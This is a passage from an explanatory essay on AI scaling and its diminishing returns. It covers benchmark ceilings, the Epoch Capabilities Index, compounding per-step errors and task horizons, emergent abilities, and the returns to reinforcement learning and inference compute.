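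In practice the ceiling is often lower than 100%, because some official answers are wrong. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. A model that knew every correct answer would therefore score only about 93%. Correcting the answers can also introduce new errors. Fourteen experts rechecked part of MMLU, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared their work with its own corrections on 100 mathematics questions. The two sets of corrections differed on one question, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

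### A forecast for MMLU-Pro

An S-shaped curve with a low ceiling can make returns to compute look very poor. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fits such a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On his curve, ten times the compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. He sums this up as 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase and concludes that scale alone won't lead to artificial general intelligence.

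The curve is poorly supported. Shukla bases it on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which also differ in their training methods. He takes its exponent, 0.34, from Hoffmann's team and calls it the exponent for compute, but it is the one for model size. The exponent for compute is 0.155. He also says that reaching 95% would take 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although a curve that levels off at 95% never reaches that value.

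Later scores fit his forecast for the top of the test quite well. On Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro, released shortly before his paper, scored 90.1%. By September 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 92.4%, a gain of 2.3 points in about ten months. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it no longer separates them well.

Compute predicts the scores less well than his curve suggests. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 used roughly nine times as much compute as Shukla thought would be enough to score 95%. It scored 85.3%, slightly below GPT-5. Developers rarely publish the compute behind their newest models, so nobody can say how many points a tenfold increase has added since he wrote.

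How large the gain of 2.3 points looks also depends on how it is measured. The share of wrong answers fell from 9.9% to 7.6%, or by about a quarter. If 5% of the questions are impossible to get right, as Shukla's ceiling implies, then almost half of the avoidable errors disappeared. As with the floor in the Chinchilla law, a small change in the assumed limit greatly changes how fast a model seems to approach it.

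### Scales with no maximum

Elo ratings avoid this problem because a chess program can always beat the previous champion, however strong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does something similar for general-purpose models by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. When the best models reach the top of one benchmark, their scores can still differ on harder ones.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses the logistic formula above to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and steepness together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date or its compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because it is hard to estimate ability precisely from scores near 0% or 100%.

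Steepness matters because some benchmarks contain tasks of very mixed difficulty. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but to go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. Ten more ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to those two. Because the scale is arbitrary, a score of 150 isn't "15% better" than 130, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, though, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how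 long the task takes a skilled person. Small differences in score may be noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 with a range from 146.6 to 152.6, so it could have been slightly better or slightly worse than GPT-5.

Recent progress looks larger on the ECI than on MMLU-Pro. Claude Fable 5 scored 91.5% on MMLU-Pro, only 5 percentage points above GPT-5's 86.5%. The news site ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had set an ECI record of 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. That score is 11 points above GPT-5's, a gap more than half as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

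An unbounded scale removes the flattening that comes from running out of questions, but the returns to compute still diminish. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, using the fact that models in the same generation were trained with the same recipe. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 on the paper's original scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a tenfold increase would cover a bit more than a third of the gap between them. This estimate is rough because each generation had only four models, and the slope for Llama 3.1 was just 60% of the slope for Llama 2.

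A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. If developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks in the index, the index will overstate what those models can do elsewhere.

### How small errors add up

A model's value may depend less on single answers than on how long it can work without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that tests of short tasks therefore make progress look slower than it is.

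Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ. If we set this equal to a required success rate s and solve for n, the longest task the model can manage has

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. At s = 0.5, an accuracy of 99% per step gives ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or 69 steps. An accuracy of 99.9% gives 693.

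| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps, but makes the longest task it can manage ten times as long. The required success rate matters just as much. Someone who needs the model to succeed 99% of the time can only give it tasks about a seventieth as long as those it could be given by someone who accepts 50%.

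Sinha and colleagues take the assumptions for this calculation from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, each based on the text so far.) If errors compound, even a fairly accurate model will eventually fail. Sinha and colleagues use the same arithmetic to stress that a small gain in accuracy can delay that failure by a lot.

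### The dictionary-sum task

To test how long models can keep carrying out a task, Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they gave it a word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Since the model was given both the numbers and the procedure, it only had to keep repeating these steps.

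Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, first without letting them reason before answering. All except the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every step right through turn 15. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though their first-step scores were almost the same. The researchers saw no sign that the benefits of size were diminishing, but they didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in a family.

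Their formula predicts better results. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn should last 69 turns, and most of these models started out close to perfect. Accuracy must therefore have fallen as the task went on, and the measurements confirmed this.

Two likely causes were the length of the conversation, which might make it harder to handle, and the model's earlier mistakes, which might lead it to make more. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its initial level, which shows that length has an effect. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this effect of errors *self-conditioning*, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way. A text that contains a lot of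 bad arithmetic is likely to continue with more of it.

Larger models handled longer tasks better, but scale didn't help with self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3's reasoning mode fixed this, keeping accuracy at turn 100 about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the reasoning models didn't refer back to their previous answers. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation also helped models that don't reason.

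In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six. Reasoning models, as of 2025, did much better. The last column gives the accuracy per step that would produce these results if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
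|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

On a benchmark of single additions, the first and last of these models would differ by less than 0.2 points, while their task lengths differ 18-fold. Still, a short computer program could do the whole task without error, and a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas real jobs rarely allow steps to be reordered. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including web shopping.

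### How much compounding explains

When errors are rare, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p. At a 50% success rate, the formula becomes approximately

H ≈ 0.69/(error rate).

Task length is therefore inversely proportional to the error rate. Halving the errors doubles the length, whether the model starts at 99% or 99.99% accuracy. Each doubling needs a smaller gain in percentage points than the last, so steady growth in task length can look like stagnation on a short test. But the model must still halve its remaining errors each time, and we can't calculate from the formula how much compute that takes.

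If errors per step fall at the same rate as the reducible loss in the original Chinchilla fit, as C^(−0.155), then task length grows as C^(0.155), with diminishing returns. Ten times the compute makes tasks only about 1.4 times as long, and doubling their length takes about 87 times the compute. At that rate, fivefold yearly growth in compute would make tasks 28% longer each year and double their length in 2.8 years. Even with Ord's twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, doubling would take 1.8 years.

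Progress has been much faster. Sinha and colleagues cite METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, which found that the time horizon on software tasks was doubling every 7 months. To match that pace under these assumptions, effective compute would have to grow 87-fold every 7 months, or about 2,000-fold a year. So compounding makes small gains in accuracy valuable, but rapid progress still requires compute or methods to improve fast enough to produce those gains.

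The exponent of 0.155 is only an assumption here, and errors on a particular kind of step may well fall faster than the average loss. Loss covers every token, including those where several different words would have been fine, whereas a step in a calculation is either right or wrong. Two relations that Ho and colleagues fitted for the capability index, from compute to capability and from capability to time horizon, together imply that ten times the compute makes tasks about 4 times as long. The second relation compares models that also differ in their methods, however, so it probably gives compute too much credit. (A later section looks at time horizons and compute in more detail.)

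There could also be a limit on accuracy. If one step in a thousand goes wrong for a reason that more compute can't fix, such as an ambiguous instruction, the model can't complete tasks longer than about 693 steps with 50% success. Like the floor on the loss, this small error rate eventually dominates as more compute reduces the other errors.

Real errors aren't independent either. Self-conditioning makes them cluster within a task, which shortens the horizon if the first error isn't already fatal. But differences between tasks can lengthen it. If the error rate is 0.1% per step on half of the tasks and 1.9% on the other half, the average is 1%. A 1% rate on every task would give a horizon of 69 steps, but success over the mixture doesn't fall to 50% until about step 115, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks and the model still completes most of the easy ones.

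Self-correction could matter more than either effect. A model that repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do damage has a tenth of the effective error rate, so it can manage tasks ten times as long. At 99% accuracy per step, that would raise the horizon from 69 steps to about 690. This improvement might come from better training or from giving the model a way to test its work, even if it predicts text no better. Sinha and colleagues don't account for such repairs in their measure of task success, and they found that telling a model to check its answers didn't fully solve self-conditioning.

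### Do jumps in ability break the link?

So far we have assumed that a model gets steadily better at useful tasks as its loss falls. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to cases where this seemed false. It called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. If such abilities are common, a smooth loss curve is of limited use in predicting what the next model can do.

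A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model adds two numbers and gets credit only if all five digits of the answer are correct. If its accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. This is the horizon formula with each digit as a step. Quanta Magazine reports that the apparent jump in addition disappeared when the researchers measured how much of each answer was right, though other scientists thought this didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

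*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports their explanation. In its tests, 19 models scored close to zero until training compute passed a certain level, and then scores rose sharply. The smaller models' results correctly predicted how the larger ones would do on every intermediate step, but not on the final one. The final step was only a simple division, so the jump probably came from errors that had accumulated over the earlier steps.

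Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in training on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark. It measured performance by accuracy and by two continuous metrics, one of which was the probability a model gave to the correct option. On all three, performance started to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

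Chance may explain some of the disagreement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on the same data with the same settings and varied only the random seed, which determines, for example, the parameters' starting values. Ability improved steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others. On this account, a model of a given size has either mostly learned a skill or mostly failed to, and larger models are more likely to have learned it. The experiments used toy models and partly retrained language models, because training a large model many times would cost too much. If the same is true of large models, a forecast based on a single training run at each size could be badly wrong even if the average result is predictable.

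### When loss predicts ability

Jumps are only one way predictions fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that performance followed a simple, predictable relation with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, got worse with scale, or went up and then down. Models may still have improved on some of the other 61%, since tasks with jumps also count as unpredictable.

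The text used to measure loss also made a difference. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational questions to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The collection that seemed to give better results for a given loss changed when they measured loss on computer code instead of web text. In another case, a task seemed to show no trend only because one project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

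Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful with a different approach. Instead of predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, they predicted accuracy directly. For a fixed ratio of training text to model size, accuracy Q followed

−ln(Q) = A/C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark and C is compute. (For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores for guessing.) They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. The law predicted the scores of models that had used up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. In a comparison with the two-stage method, the direct method was off by 1.5 points and the two-stage method by about 4.5, because errors in the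 first stage carried over into the second.

Their law also fits neatly with the horizon formula. If every step of a task is as hard as a question on such a benchmark, p equals Q, and

H = −ln(s) × C^α/A.

Task length is then an exact power law in compute, with exponent α. An α of 0.155 would give the earlier 1.4-fold gain per tenfold increase in compute, and an α of 1 would make task length proportional to compute. Each benchmark has its own α, so the gain in task length varies by benchmark. The law assumes that accuracy can reach 100%, but Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks with faulty questions.

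This success depended on fairly strict conditions. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law without results within 5 points of guessing, which were too noisy. Models trained only on C4 did little better than chance on code and mathematics, so the law applies only to a given mixture of training text. The researchers also tested the models straight after pre-training, whereas the models people use are trained further. These limits explain much of the contrast with the results of Lourie and colleagues, who studied a wider set of tasks and models trained on different text.

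Average loss may also be too crude a measure. Two models can have the same average loss while one is better at predicting numbers and the other at predicting names, and that difference could matter a great deal on a mathematics test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves.

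Despite these failures, loss is a good guide to ability when the training text stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, regardless of their size, architecture or way of dividing text into tokens. Their own experiments suggest that poor tuning causes some of the trouble in small models. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they found no scaling law for loss, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. Any prediction of ability based on small, badly tuned models will have the same problem.

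The condition about data matters a lot when comparing real models, because developers change their training text from one generation to the next. If better data caused much of the recent progress, as Millidge argues, a formula that predicts loss from compute and ability from loss will miss part of that progress.

A model's pre-training loss may still predict its ability after later stages of training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human chess games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. With the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles afterwards. The pattern was similar when a billion-parameter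 language model was trained on mathematics. Versions with longer pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and ended up better at mathematics.

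## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on reasoning at run time

The scaling laws for loss cover only pre-training. Since 2024, developers have also put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning (RL), which here means rewarding a language model for right answers, and into inference. *Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses when it answers, including any reasoning it writes out first. RL and inference compute both have diminishing returns, but their curves differ from the one for pre-training.

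### What the compute pays for

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes several attempts at each problem and a program checks the final answers. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write attempts like the successful ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports fairly small runs of 200 steps. Each step used 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt, so a run produced about 1.6 million attempts and up to 27 billion tokens.

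Each token takes somewhat more compute in this kind of RL than in pre-training, because the model has to write it before learning from it. The model also learns much less from each token. In pre-training it gets a correction on every token, but here it gets one right-or-wrong mark for an attempt thousands of tokens long. If all the attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, because the usual algorithms compare attempts with one another. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that this kind of RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

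RL used little compute at first. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3.

Inference compute doesn't change the model. Reasoning for 30 times as many tokens costs roughly 30 times as much. The developer pays this cost again for every answer, whereas the cost of training doesn't grow with the number of users.

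A tenfold increase in RL compute may add almost nothing to the training bill if the developer had spent little on RL before, while a tenfold increase in inference compute multiplies the cost of every query. Researchers also usually measure the results of RL and inference by the share of problems solved, which can't go above 100%.

### How to read the o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, contains two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. One plots accuracy against compute used in training, and the other plots it against compute used while answering. The dots rise in a fairly straight line in both.

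The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord reads each as covering about a hundredfold range. On the right-hand plot, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, so each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 points. On an ordinary axis the line would bend sharply, because the first tenth of the compute takes accuracy to 50% and the remaining nine-tenths add only another 30 points. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord writes that he has seen many people get excited about o1 and o3 because they misread such results.

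The label on the left-hand plot, "train-time compute", is also ambiguous. Epoch AI argues that it must refer to RL alone, because if it meant all training, OpenAI would have had to make many versions of o1 whose pre-training was far from complete.

OpenAI also reports scores for using inference compute to make many attempts at each problem. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Going from one attempt to 64 added about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, far fewer than the 30 on the chart, although gains have to shrink as scores near 100%.

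### Ord's comparison of RL and inference

Ord's argument starts from his earlier finding that longer reasoning provided most of the improvement when developers first turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. Reinforcement learning (RL) helped somewhat even when answer length stayed the same, but it helped more by teaching the model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. In his illustration, RL increased the compute used for training by about 1% and the compute needed to run the model at its best by a factor of 30.

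He then compares the slopes of the o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line is about half as steep, he concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times the RL compute.

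OpenAI's launch video for o3 had a similar chart, in which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of RL compute across o1 and o3. The estimate that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the compute is reasonably good as an order of magnitude. I get between about 4,000 and 11,000 times, depending on which chart I use and whether I assume equal gains in percentage points or in the odds of a right answer.

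Ord finds the same ratio when comparing models. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of programming and graduate-level science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 received, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

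He cites estimates by Andy Jones and Epoch AI that a 100-fold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute to match a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, which is roughly the step between GPT models. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres the size of the original and then using five years of the world's electricity.

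I trust the million-fold figure much less than the 10,000-fold one. The conversion from pre-training to inference is rough, and the next step squares any error in it. If 100 times the training compute were worth only 300 times the inference compute, the figure would be 90,000 instead of a million.

Ord connects the shallow slope to the scarcity of information in RL. This scarcity can explain the slope only if it gets worse during training, as it does when attempts become longer, because a constant scarcity would shift the whole line sideways without flattening it. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic axis.

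He concludes that RL has been worth the compute only because it started so small. By his estimate, RL compute had grown about a million-fold by October 2025, while total training costs had at most doubled. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From that point, using ten times as much compute for RL would multiply total training compute by 5.5. He therefore expects most further gains from compute to come from longer reasoning, which users have to pay for each time they use the model.

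### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more reasoning often seems cheaper than more RL for problems a model can already solve with enough reasoning. But RL also lets a model do some tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference doesn't apply to those tasks, though he is probably right that RL makes many of them possible by letting the model use longer outputs.

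Epoch AI also objects that the 10,000-fold figure comes from very little data, in charts with no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably raised the gain from a given increase in RL compute since then.

The cost of reasoning may also be temporary. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates an overall fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models responsible for much of it.

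Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, objects to counting every increase in tokens as inference scaling, since people also take longer to do bigger jobs. If a new model takes on tasks twice as long and uses twice the compute, its cost as a fraction of a human's wage hasn't changed. He considers it worrying when a model improves only by raising that fraction. He suspects that most of the progress in 2025 didn't depend on raising it, with some exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His graphs use made-up data to illustrate the distinction, so they aren't evidence that he is right.

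Ord replied with cost data from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. At low budgets, some models' time horizons grew much faster than their spending, which supports Greenblatt's case. But the curves of time horizon against spending crossed for several OpenAI models, so the newer model wasn't always cheaper for a task of a given length. Greenblatt answered that the curves show only what agents had achieved by the point where they were cut off, and that an agent that knew it had a small budget might work differently and do better. Ord accepted the point, so the share of progress due to rising cost per unit of human work remains unmeasured.

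In the February discussion with readers (Tremlett and Ord), Ord also gave a more gradual timetable than his essay had suggested. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute at the leading companies, and then perhaps tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that these companies could afford a training run of that size. He stressed that RL works best where a program can check the answer and where developers care enough to build the training tasks. Benchmarks tend to cover those areas, so they may overstate how much models have improved elsewhere.

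In a later comment, Ord guesses that the gains from longer reasoning become somewhat smaller once GPT-5.6 Sol fills its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. The window holds a million tokens, and to reason for longer than that, the model has to continue from a compressed summary of its earlier work. Existing scaling curves stop too early to show whether this happens.

### An S-shaped law for reinforcement learning

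Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the same problems repeatedly. Every 100 steps the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the share of successful attempts, R, with

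R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is RL compute and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL. M is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling.

They first compared training methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Then they undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted each curve to the first half of a run and checked it against the second half. They did the same for their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the predictions came close each time.

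| Choice | What changed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in the last layer | More precise numbers | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Loss function | Two newer rules (CISPO and GSPO) instead of DAPO | Higher ceiling |
| Length of attempts | 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Batch size | More problems per step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Model size | A much larger mixture-of-experts model | Much higher ceiling |
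| Scheduling | Writing attempts and training on them at the same time, with less waiting | Faster, with about the same ceiling |
| Averaging and rescaling of rewards | Several common variants | Mostly speed |

Numerical precision matters because one set of chips generates the attempts and another does the training. Their software gives slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training rule uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches can distort the learning.

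The division between ceiling and speed is less clean than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, even for precision and the loss function. Most of the difference was in speed. A choice that greatly improves a weak recipe may add little to a good one. Ceilings also varied by about 0.02 between runs of the same recipe, so differences that small aren't meaningful.

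Longer attempts and larger batches both do worse early in training and better later. Khatri and colleagues cite the bitter lesson when discussing this pattern. LSTMs and Transformers show the same kind of crossover.

The returns in Khatri's experiments look far better than Ord's until the model nears its ceiling. In the 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. At that value, going from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain takes four times the compute. If Ord's line for o1 is the middle of an S-curve running from 0 to 100%, his 10,000-fold figure implies a B of about 0.3. But Khatri's curve describes one model and one set of problems, with a ceiling of about 0.61. Near that ceiling, more of the same training does almost nothing, and further progress has to come from something that raises the ceiling. The larger model in the experiments outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as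 much RL compute. OpenAI's charts may combine several improvements of this kind, which would stretch the curve over a much wider range of compute.

### Tests on other models and tasks

Research from 2026 suggests that RL is less predictable outside Khatri's set-up. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and fitted both S-shaped curves and straight lines on a logarithmic axis to the results. Both shapes can describe the middle of a run, but how well they predicted the later part depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

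In the experiments, RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but its effects on other subjects varied. Training Qwen and Gemma on the same problems often made one better and the other worse at another subject. A developer therefore can't use a formula fitted to success on one kind of problem to predict how the same compute will affect a model's general ability.

The effect of RL also depends on the number of attempts allowed. After RL, models usually solved more mathematics problems than the original model on the first attempt, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, RL raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues attribute both outcomes to a change in which strategies the model tries. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before RL and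 2.66 afterwards, counted over equal numbers of answers. Using fewer strategies helps if they are the right ones, but otherwise the model misses solutions it would occasionally have found.

In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of some correct moves that the model had been very unlikely to choose, but it also reinforced wrong ones. The larger models' success rate within 16 attempts barely improved, and additional pre-training often raised it more than additional RL did.

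Meta reports a better result for Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. The model's success rates with one attempt and within 16 attempts both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. However, these scores come from the training problems. Counting steps instead of FLOP could also make the returns look better than they are, since each step takes more compute as attempts get longer.

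### Where the next unit of compute does most

If returns are logarithmic, one more operation at a stage of training improves performance by an amount proportional to m/C, where m is now the gain from a tenfold increase in that stage's compute and C is the compute already spent there. A stage with a small m can therefore be the best place to add compute if its C is small enough. The best split gives each stage compute in proportion to its m.

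Ord's conversions imply that a tenfold increase in pre-training is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL. In the February discussion, he therefore suggested a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 for pre-training, RL and inference, though he expects pre-training's share to fall as good text runs out. The table uses his 3:1 ratio for pre-training and RL.

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Effect of ten times the RL on total training compute | Gain from one more operation of RL, compared with pre-training |
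|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 33 times as large |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 3.3 times as large |
| 100% | 5.5 times | a third as large |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | a thirtieth as large |

Even on Ord's pessimistic figures, developers were right to move compute into RL when it used 1% as much as pre-training. By the same figures, they should stop favouring RL once it uses about a third as much.

Shen and colleagues looked for the best split experimentally, using 36 combinations of pre-training and RL in chess. Their law combines the two stages as

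R = f(L) + g·log₁₀(C/C₀),

where R is the share of puzzles solved, L is the pre-training loss, C is RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The slope g is larger for models that have trained on more games.

With a small budget, almost all compute should go into pre-training, because RL does little for a weak model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Extending Shen's law to other sizes gave about 20% at 50 million parameters and 28% at 680 million. Ord's ratio gives 25%, but the match is probably luck, because chess puzzles are so different from the tasks behind his estimate. Shen's law also has no ceiling, because most of the runs were too short to locate one. If RL levels off as Khatri found, its best share can't keep rising for the same model and problems.

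### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI faced this choice in 2025. GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, mostly for pre-training. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" for the company. GPT-5, released in August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it at many useful tasks.

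Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to better returns from post-training, meaning all the stages after pre-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. An extra dollar spent on post-training therefore helped at least 100 times as much as one spent on pre-training.

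In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

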